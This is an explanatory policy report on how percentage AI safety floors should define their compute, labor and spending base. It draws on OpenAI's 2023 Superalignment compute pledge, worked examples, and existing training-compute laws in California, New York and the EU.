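# What a Percentage AI Safety Floor Is a Percentage Of: Defining the Compute and Labor Base

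## Percentage safety floors and what past pledges measured

A percentage safety floor is a rule that requires an AI developer to put at least a stated share of its resources into safety work. The rule may be a law, a license condition or a public promise by the developer. The numerator is the work that whoever applies the rule accepts as safety work. The denominator, or base, is the quantity of resources that the percentage applies to. Percentages alone are not enough to compare two floors, because a high percentage of a small base can come to less safety work than a low percentage of a large one.

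The resources in question are compute and labor. Compute is processing time on the specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data, and the final training run produces the version a developer releases or uses. Developers also use compute for trial runs, for generating training data and for models they never release. Experiment compute is the compute used for all such development work outside final training runs.

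Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. Customer inference means running finished models to answer people and firms outside the developer. Internal use, or internal deployment, means running models for the developer's own staff, systems and research. Research compute covers final training runs, experiments, safety research and running models to do research.

These uses compete for the same hardware. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a developer should divide its chips, treating every unit of compute used for safety research as one that neither serves customers nor advances capability. Gan also cites a filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If a chip can serve a customer in the morning and run an experiment in the afternoon, the categories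 in a floor describe how the developer used the chip in a given hour, and only the developer's records can show that use.

Labor means research staff and, increasingly, agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work such as writing code or running experiments with limited human direction. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Agents are hard to classify in a floor because they do the work of staff but use compute, so the same work could be counted in the base as labor, as internal use, or as both.

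The example developer, an invented company, uses 1,000 units of compute a year: 80 for final training runs, 370 for experiments, 120 for internal use, 400 for customer inference and 30 for safety research. Whether those 30 units meet a 20% floor depends on which compute the 20% is a percentage of.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge, word by word

The best-known promise of this kind is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. In it, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI made its compute promise twice in the announcement. Directly after introducing the team, it dedicated 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on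 aligning superintelligence.

The words "to date" suggest a fixed stock, the compute OpenAI had on the day of the announcement, which would exclude chips it acquired in 2024. But "secured" is ambiguous because OpenAI rents hardware and orders it years ahead. It could cover only the chips already running in July 2023, or also the chips under contract for later delivery, which might be most of what OpenAI then expected to use until 2027. OpenAI gave no quantity for either.

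"Over the next four years" is also ambiguous. It could modify "dedicating", which makes it a schedule for using up the fixed stock, or "secured", which makes the base grow with everything OpenAI acquires until mid-2027. The second reading is hard to reconcile with "to date", but press coverage could easily have led readers to it. The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20% of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, shortened the promise in its newsletter to "20% of OpenAI's compute", with no date.

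A calculation for the example developer shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose it makes the same promise at the start of a year in which it has 1,000 units of compute, and its compute then doubles every year. Over four years it uses 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 units, or 15,000 in all.

| Reading of the promise | Safety compute, years 1 to 4 | Total | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
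| A fifth of each year's compute | 200, 400, 800, 1,600 | 3,000 | 20% |
| A fifth of the chips held on the day of the promise, running for four years | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 800 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's compute, spread evenly over four years | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 200 | 1.3% |

The largest obligation is fifteen times the smallest, though all three are good-faith readings of the same sentence. Growth causes most of the spread. Gan points out that a constant share of a growing stock is a growing amount of compute. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a 5% safety share covers twice as many chips after half a year. A fixed amount shrinks as a share of a growing stock. The developer that sets aside 200 units every year gives safety 20% of its compute in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth.

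The wording fits a fixed stock of chips better than a growing one. It gives no basis for choosing between the 800 units and the 200, because the amount of computing a stock provides cannot be calculated without specifying how long the chips will run.

The pledge was just as unclear about which safety work counted. Its opening lines tie the compute to the new team. Later, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The most natural reading is that OpenAI meant to count work on aligning superintelligence, whichever team did it. That would cover more than one team's budget but much less than everything a company might call safety.

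### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, when both of the team's leaders left. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never had anything close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. According to these sources, the team got a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. They said researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond their allocation, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests.

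One source told Kahn that nobody had set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

It seems safe to conclude that the team was short of chips and that OpenAI's leadership knew it. Fortune's six sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. But none of the six thought the team had enough chips, and Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". The sources differed on when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start.

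It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. If most of the compute could come in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, no outsider could have established a breach in May 2024. A back-loaded schedule would also take up only a small share of a growing company's compute. Under the 200-unit version of the promise, the example developer could provide 10 units a year for three years and the remaining 170 in the fourth, which would be about 2% of its compute for that year.

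Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more exact figure in their April 2026 New Yorker article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" According to a second-hand summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, they found that the Superalignment team received only 1–2% of compute. The two reporters discussed the article on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

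The 1–2% figure agrees with what Kahn's sources described, but the size of the shortfall again depends on the base. If the promise was 20%, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of it. If the promise was an even 5% a year, the team received between a fifth and two fifths. The gap narrows further if the 1–2% is a share of OpenAI's compute in early 2024, because the promise concerned the smaller stock of July 2023. It is unclear from the summary which compute the reporters meant. The figure also covers only one team, so it leaves out any alignment work done by others. It is useful evidence that the allocation was small, but a weak measure of the breach because there was no agreed way to measure the promise itself.

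### OpenAI's later account

In a summer 2024 letter to Altman, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. The senators had already dropped "secured to date" from the base. They asked OpenAI to give the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes on 31 July, saying the company would uphold its promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources over multiple years. Because the answer was yes, OpenAI did not have to give the senators a figure. The letter itself referred to the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" by the previous July. It added that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not one specific team. Altman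 repeated this the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced, describing the promise as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for safety efforts "across the entire company".

The 2023 text partly supports OpenAI's account, since the company said then that many teams would contribute. But it said they would contribute to aligning superintelligence, and "safety efforts" is a much broader category. Under the broader wording, OpenAI could arguably count the chips it uses to screen ChatGPT conversations for misuse, work it had distinguished from the new team's in 2023. Altman's post also left out any date, which on its face makes the base larger. A broader category makes the floor easier to meet, but a larger base makes it harder. OpenAI published no calculation showing the net effect, so readers cannot tell whether the August 2024 promise was weaker or stronger than the July 2023 one.

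### Calls for a third of research budgets

Other proposals define the floor as a share of spending. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in the journal Science in 2024 for a floor that Gan describes as at least a third of AI R&D budgets devoted to safety and ethical use. Signatories of an October 2023 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had similarly asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI R&D spending to safety.

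A research budget differs from OpenAI's base in several ways. It includes salaries as well as chips, so a company can meet the floor by hiring. It renews every year, which removes the puzzle about a fixed stock. R&D ordinarily excludes the cost of serving customers, though people could argue about internal use, where the same model may draft marketing copy and debug training runs. The two calls also differ from each other in smaller ways. "Ethical use" admits work that "safety" might not. The difference between budgeted and actual spending also matters, because a company that revises its compute allocation every quarter, as Kahn's sources say OpenAI did, can end the year far from its plan.

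Any fraction of this kind also raises a point of arithmetic that is easy to miss, which is whether the safety work is itself part of the base. Write *s* for counted safety work, *R* for all other research and *f* for the floor. If safety work is inside the base, the rule is

*s* / (*s* + *R*) ≥ *f*, which means *s* ≥ *f R* / (1 − *f*).

If safety research is outside the base, the rule is *s* ≥ *f R*. Suppose the example developer keeps using 450 units for final training runs and experiments combined, and faces a floor of one third. It then needs 225 units of safety research if safety counts in the base, and 150 if it does not. "A third of the budget" most naturally includes safety in the base. "A third of what the company spends on capabilities" would exclude it, and a drafter who chose that wording might not notice that it cuts the obligation by a third.

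In both calls, scientists who wanted a high floor defined it in terms of research money, but neither call was a commitment by a developer. The one large developer that made a public promise chose compute as its measure.

### Pacing proposals and the White House accord

In 2026 the debate moved from safety budgets to the speed of AI research as a whole. In July, employees at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. The copy reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) has 1,224 signatures, and the count later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development later, but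 they did not ask for a slowdown now or specify a percentage of any resource.

Others then tried to specify what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed that policymakers identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and talent from those activities to serving customers and building new applications, or to research on safety and societal resilience. This is not a safety floor, because a developer could comply by using all the freed compute to serve customers. It would still need much of the same bookkeeping as a floor, because checking whether a company has moved compute from automated research to customer inference requires distinguishing the two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came closer to a floor by proposing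 minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research.

Governments have not taken up the idea of percentage safety floors. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of them sets a share of compute, staff or money for safety. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting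 optimism and self-policing. The external auditors would assess whether a company's controls work, so the size of its safety staff would not determine whether it passed.

### What a definition of the base has to settle

Anyone writing a percentage floor today therefore has little precedent to copy, and the OpenAI dispute is the best guide to what needs defining. The drafter has to specify whether final training runs, experiments, internal use, customer inference and safety research itself each belong in the base. The drafter also has to fix the period, since "to date" and "over the next four years" damaged OpenAI's pledge as much as any disagreement about what safety is.

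A percentage floor also needs a unit. OpenAI promised compute, the scientists asked for money, and a rule about labor might use headcount or workdays and might or might not include AI agents. Compute needs a common measure, because a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one. One candidate is the chip-hour, meaning one chip of a stated reference type available for one hour. Without a measure like this, a developer could give its safety researchers its oldest hardware and still report a large share.

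The base depends on which companies the rule covers. When OpenAI wrote of the compute "we've secured", it did not say who "we" were. A developer may have affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. It may also depend on a cloud partner, an outside company that supplies it with chips or runs its models for customers. If the developer moves work to an affiliate or a cloud partner, that work can drop out of the base even though the work itself hasn't changed.

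Last, someone has to decide whose records count. In OpenAI's case, only people inside the company knew how much compute the team received. The public learned of it through anonymous sources and a magazine investigation, and the 1–2% figure came out three years after the promise. The same work will rarely be categorized the same way in a developer's logs of which jobs ran on which chips, its cloud partner's invoices, and its finance department's budget.

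## How the choice of base and unit changes the obligation

The example developer's 30 units of safety research are a different share of each base. For each of four bases, the table gives that share and the units of safety work that three floors would require.

| Base | Size | Safety share | 5% floor | 10% floor | 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 80 | 30/80 = 37.5% | 4, met | 8, met | 20, met |
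| Final training runs, experiments and safety research | 480 | 30/480 = 6.25% | 24, met | 48, missed | 120, missed |
| The same, plus internal use | 600 | 30/600 = 5% | 30, just met | 60, missed | 150, missed |
| All compute | 1,000 | 30/1,000 = 3% | 50, missed | 100, missed | 250, missed |

The same safety program equals 37.5% of the compute used for final training runs but only 3% of all compute, so it meets a 25% floor on the first base and fails a 5% floor on the second. A developer free to choose its own base could truthfully advertise either figure. The 37.5% is an unusual share because safety research is not part of a final training run, so the figure can exceed 100%. With 100 units of safety research, the developer would report 125%.

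### What a floor adds to the cost of other work

If the floor is *r* and the base is *B*, the required safety work is *rB*, which gives the amounts in the table. Those amounts are right if the base stays the same size, as it does when the developer moves chips from other work in the base to safety researchers. On the 600-unit base with a 10% floor, reassigning 30 units of experiments is enough, because it brings safety work to 60 units, a tenth of 600.

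If the developer instead buys new chips for safety research, the base grows too, so the earlier formula for a research budget that includes safety applies. With *C* units of other work in the base and a floor of *r*, the developer needs *rC* / (1 − *r*) units of safety research. For 570 units of other work and a 10% floor, that is 63.3 units.

The fraction *r* / (1 − *r*) is also the amount of safety work that each further unit of other work requires. This is 0.053 units under a 5% floor, 0.11 under a 10% floor and 0.33 under a 25% floor. If all compute costs the same, a 25% floor makes capability work a third more expensive for a developer exactly at the floor. A developer well above the floor pays nothing extra until its safety share falls to the floor.

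Many US states apply the same formula to electricity, requiring a minimum share of power to come from renewable sources. Generators prove compliance with certificates. Fischer (2009), in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, calculates that a required share of α means α / (1 − α) certificates for each additional unit of non-renewable power. She shows that the rule works as a tax on non-renewable power and a subsidy to renewable power, whose generators sell the certificates. An AI developer would have no certificates to sell, but under a binding 10% floor, extra safety work would still be valuable to it because each unit would allow nine units of other work.

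### Adjusting the percentage to fit the base

In a single year, a lower percentage can make up for a larger base. For the example developer, 37.5% of final training runs, 5% of the 600-unit base and 3% of all compute each come to 30 units. But the three rules require different amounts once the developer divides its compute differently among activities. The next table doubles one activity at a time and holds the others constant.

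| What doubles | 37.5% of final training runs | 5% of research and internal use | 3% of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Final training runs | 60 | 34 | 32.4 |
| Experiments | 30 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| Internal use | 30 | 36 | 33.6 |
| Customer inference | 30 | 30 | 42 |

The choice of base is harmless when the part left out is fixed. Fischer's model excludes nuclear and large hydroelectric plants, whose output is fixed, so including them would only change how demanding a given percentage is. Few things about an AI developer's compute are fixed in that way, so the base also determines which kinds of growth will increase the obligation beyond the size the percentage sets today.

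### Relabelling work and moving it out

A developer that falls short of the floor can do more safety work or cut other work. It can also raise the ratio without changing what it does, either by relabelling other work as safety work or by moving other work out of the base. For example, it could have an affiliate do the work or record experiments as customer inference.

A 10% floor on the 600-unit base requires 60 units of safety work, and the developer has 30. Each unit it relabels as safety work closes the gap by one unit, so it would have to relabel 30. Each unit it moves out of the base lowers the requirement by only *r*, or 0.1 units, so it would have to move out 300, which means all its internal use and almost half its experiments. That would leave a base of 300 units, of which its 30 units of safety work are exactly 10%.

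With a floor of *r*, closing a gap by moving work out of the base takes 1/*r* times as many units as closing it by relabelling. The multiple is 20 for a 5% floor and 4 for a 25% floor, so moving work out becomes relatively more attractive as floors rise.

Moving out 300 units can still be cheaper than relabelling 30. Under a 10% floor, it is cheaper whenever moving a unit costs less than a tenth as much as relabelling one. If relabelling costs $100,000 per unit in paperwork and expected penalties, relabelling 30 units costs $3 million, and the developer would prefer to move out 300 units if it could do so for less than $10,000 each.

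That could easily happen, because relabelling gets harder as it goes on, while moving units out of the base may not. The developer will start by relabelling work that has some plausible connection to safety, and by the thirtieth unit it will have doubled its reported safety program and given an auditor good reason to look closely. A move may take one contract with an affiliate, at much the same legal cost for 300 units as for 30. It may also be lawful under a badly written rule, while relabelling usually requires a false statement. The developer can also combine the two. If it moves out its 120 units of internal use, the requirement falls to 48, and it has only 18 units left to relabel.

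A Chinese tax program is the closest real test of these incentives. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied how the program, after a 2008 reform, cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for qualifying firms whose R&D spending exceeded a set share of sales. The share was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their size. At the same thresholds, their other administrative expenses dropped sharply as a share of sales, which suggests many had relabelled ordinary overheads as R&D. The economists used a model to estimate that 24.2% of all reported R&D was relabelled. They acknowledge that some of the drop could reflect a real shift of resources into R&D, or better records of previously undercounted R&D.

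Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms understated their sales to raise the ratio. They point to the value-added tax system, which gives the authorities invoices from a firm's trading partners, and to managers' reluctance to understate sales when others use them to judge their performance. Firms also had less reason to hide sales than to relabel expenses, because at a 3% threshold a firm would have to hide about 33 yuan of sales to raise the ratio as much as it would by relabeling one yuan of expenses.

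This is strong evidence that companies relabel work when a percentage rule rewards it. It gives less reassurance that the base will be reported accurately, because when an AI developer moves a job from one internal category to another, no trading partner has an invoice that would reveal the change.

American health insurers face a similar floor on the share of premiums they spend on medical claims and improving the quality of care. Born, Tice Sirmans and Steinorth (2023), in *Health insurers' use of quality improvement expenses*, examine how insurers use the quality category to reach the minimum. Claims are payments to outsiders. Quality improvement leaves an insurer more room for judgment because it covers activities as broad as improving patient safety and preventing hospital readmissions, and "safety research" is at least as broad a category.

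### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

There is no agreed unit of compute, though all these calculations assume one. The obvious options are arithmetic operations, chip-hours and dollars, and a developer's safety share can differ greatly depending on which is used.

Existing AI laws mostly count operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model. They calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Real jobs run below the rated speed, some much further below it than others. Suppose safety researchers have 10 of 100 identical chips but run many small tests that reach 20% of the rated speed, while the other 90 chips run large jobs at 40%. The safety researchers then account for 10% of the chips but 5.3% of the operations. For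 a floor, 10% is the better figure because it reflects what the developer gave up.

Operation counts also depend on conventions about which operations to include. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticize the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They write that under this guidance developers count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches (versions of a model they tried and dropped). Heim and Koessler recommend the same guidance and think its exact details are not critical, since the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year.

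Both positions are reasonable for a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, where a modest error seldom matters, but such an error matters much more for a percentage. If 200 of the example developer's 370 units of experiments were discarded branches, leaving them out would shrink the base from 480 units to 280 and raise the safety share from 6.25% to 10.7%, enough to meet a 10% floor the developer had been failing.

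Chip-hours avoid most of this, because an hour on a chip counts the same whatever the chip is calculating, but they need a conversion between old and new hardware. For example, the research group Epoch AI expresses developers' capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the electrical power behind it grew less than tenfold. Most of the difference comes from newer chips doing more work for the same power.

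The conversion can greatly change a share. If safety researchers have 20 old chips and everyone else has 80 new ones that are each three times as fast, the safety share is 20% before conversion and 20/260, or 7.7%, after it.

Dollars make it easy to add up different kinds of resources, but identical chip-hours can have very different prices. Suppose safety research uses 10 of a developer's 100 chip-hours. The developer rents those 10 on short contracts at $3 an hour and books the other 90 at $1 an hour. Safety then accounts for 10% of the chip-hours but 25% of the spending ($30 of $120). If the prices were reversed, the same 10 hours would account for 3.6% of the spending ($10 of $280).

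Price gaps like this can arise without trickery. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while some customers renewed old contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. If a developer had rented 90 chips at the October price and then 10 for its safety team at the March price, the safety team would have had 10% of the chips but accounted for 13.3% of the rent.

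The same dollar floor would measure different things at companies that rent their chips and companies that own them. A developer that rents records the rent as a cost, while one that owns its chips spreads the purchase price over the years it expects to use them, and can change that estimate. A $30,000 chip costs $1.14 an hour over three years of continuous use and $0.57 over six, before electricity and maintenance. If the safety team uses rented chips and everyone else uses owned ones, a longer estimate lowers the recorded cost of the owned chips, which raises the safety share without giving the team any more compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips their parent companies own, at whatever internal price the parent sets.

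A drafter can remove these distortions by requiring that every chip-hour be converted to dollars at the same average price. But the dollar share then equals the chip-hour share, so the conversion adds nothing when the base includes only compute.

Idle chips make safety's share of compute depend on whether a rule counts reserved chips or chips in use. Suppose a developer with 100 chips reserves 20 for safety research, but the safety team runs jobs on only 5 while the other 80 are busy. Safety has 20% of the chips by reservation but 5/85, or 5.9%, by use. A rule based on reservations would let the developer meet its floor with idle chips. Counting idle hours in the base but never as safety work gives 5%, but this penalizes developers for keeping spare capacity for busy periods. Dividing idle hours in proportion to actual use gives 5.9% again and seems the fairest treatment, though a safety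 team could still run pointless jobs to use up its hours.

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can keep one low by raising the other. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot. A developer that buys answers from another company's model knows exactly what it spent but can only guess how much compute was used. The equivalent for a safety floor would be to require the minimum share in both units. A developer that devotes 10% of its chip-hours and 25% of its spending to safety would then fail a 20% floor. This requires auditing two sets of records, so it is probably worthwhile only where outside purchases are a large part of the base.

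### Wages in a money base

A base that includes both people and compute is hard to measure in anything but money. A floor on total research spending counts a dollar of salary the same as a dollar of compute, so a developer could meet it by spending mostly on one, although a safety team needs both. Both can be large parts of the budget. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

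Assume for simplicity that all of MiniMax's staff costs count as research. The base is then $190 million, and a 10% floor requires $19 million. The company could meet that floor without creating a working research program, either by assigning 40% of its payroll to safety with no compute or by assigning 13% of its R&D compute to safety with no staff.

Chip prices would also affect the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking compute as a share of R&D spending, and warns that chip prices or wasteful use can raise the figure. If MiniMax met the floor entirely with salaries and its compute costs then rose by 38%, as H100 rents did over the winter of 2025–26, its safety share would fall from 10% to 7.8% even though nobody had left the safety team. Separate floors for compute and labor would prevent both problems, but would require defining two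 bases.

### Tests for a good base

Heim and Koessler judge regulatory metrics by whether they track risk and cost, whether regulators can measure them easily and early, whether outsiders can verify them, and whether developers can get around them. These criteria were meant for thresholds that single out models for closer scrutiny, so they need some changes for a percentage floor. A good base for a floor tracks the activity that creates the risk and is something an auditor can count. It also makes it costly for developers to move work outside the base, and does not increase their obligation when they grow in harmless ways.

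A floor is supposed to make safety work grow with the danger, so its base should track risk. If the base includes only final training runs, the example developer could double its experiments without owing any more safety research. That base would not track risk if the main worry is what those experiments might produce.

How hard a base is to measure depends partly on how many uses of compute an auditor has to separate. Chan and colleagues expect that leading developers already track their compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, and that sorting it by use is the hard part. Measuring total compute requires no sorting, but the 480-unit base requires the auditor to separate experiments from both internal use and customer inference. Whichever base is used, someone still has to decide what counts as safety work.

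A base is hard to evade if a developer has to give up something it wants in order to shrink it. Sales worked well as a base in China partly because firms wanted their sales to be high. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is hard to evade because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. This holds when the developer actually uses less compute, but a developer that moves the same work outside a narrow base gives up nothing. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model DeepSeek had used to teach V3.

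Harmless growth is the hardest of these to judge because people disagree about which growth is harmless, though some cases are fairly clear. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data, if they can justify each exclusion to an auditor. Suppose the example developer uses 20 units for such filtering, and the rule counts only research as safety work. If the filtering stays in the base, a 10% floor requires another 0.11 units of safety research for each additional unit of filtering. Excluding the 20 units lowers the total requirement from 60 units to 58.

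Developers will also try to pass off ordinary work as exempt, but they gain less from this than from relabelling it as safety work. Under a 10% floor, wrongly excluding a unit of ordinary work from the base lowers the requirement by 0.1 units, while wrongly counting it as safety work adds a full unit toward meeting the requirement. A drafter who is unsure about some kind of protective work therefore risks less by exempting it than by counting it as safety work.

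## Using training and experiment compute as the base

The final training run is the narrowest base a drafter is likely to consider. Lawmakers have already defined training compute, so a drafter can borrow their wording, and large runs are easy to find in a developer's records. Chan and colleagues note that pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, requires months of planning and reserved hardware. Epoch AI, writing jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, adds that auditors can check training compute after a run and compare it across companies.

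### What existing laws count as training compute

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

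The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's RAISE Act the same wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed a clause in the original act covering any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

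The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward that total. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

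In its guidelines, the European Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation. It also leaves out compute used for evaluations, for training a larger model that the developer distills into the released one, and for training reward models, which score another model's answers. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

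| Does this compute count? | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Text is silent |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Text is silent |
| Training a larger model to teach the released one | No | Text is silent |
| Training reward models | No | Text is silent |
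| Evaluations | No | Text is silent |

Neither state specifies whether failed runs count, but they probably do not, because "original training run" most naturally refers to the run that produced the model.

A floor cannot use these definitions unchanged, because the laws measure training compute one model at a time, to decide which models to regulate, and a floor is a percentage of a developer's total for a year. Adding up the legal figures would count some compute twice. Suppose the example developer uses 60 of its 80 units on an original run and then 10 units on each of two released versions. The original run counts toward both versions, so each has a legal total of 70 units, and the sum is 140. A floor should count each chip-hour once, in the year the chip ran. It should also cover runs of every size, or a developer could avoid it by training several models just below the legal threshold.

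The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer whose final runs used 104 units of compute could report 80 and owe 23% less safety work.

### Final runs as a share of research spending

Even if auditors could measure final training runs perfectly, a base that counted only those runs would leave out most of what developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, with only about $0.5 billion of that going to final training runs for the models it released.

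The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so it relies on projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate what OpenAI incurred in 2024. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would be about 7% of it instead of 10%.

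The $0.5 billion is less certain. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it, and Epoch AI estimated that model's cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. The three low figures give $130 million and the three high ones give $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute.

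OpenAI's accounts also show why a drafter needs to define "training compute". The $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training is about six times Epoch AI's estimate for final runs, and Epoch AI does not know how the company distinguishes training from research. A 10% floor on "training" would have required $300 million of safety work under OpenAI's classification, but about $50 million if it covered only final runs.

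Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
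| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the R&D totals come from the companies themselves and the final runs are estimates. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, then converted the operations in each model's training into dollars:

cost = operations / (chip's rated operations per hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour.

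Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pre-training. Their main text gives 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1–10%. This difference is large because halving utilization doubles the estimated cost.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training compute went to a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes the work on them. The total may also be wrong, since $141 million for a full year is hard to reconcile with the $142 million Epoch AI gives elsewhere for only the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers, so its true total is higher and its share for final runs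 may be lower.

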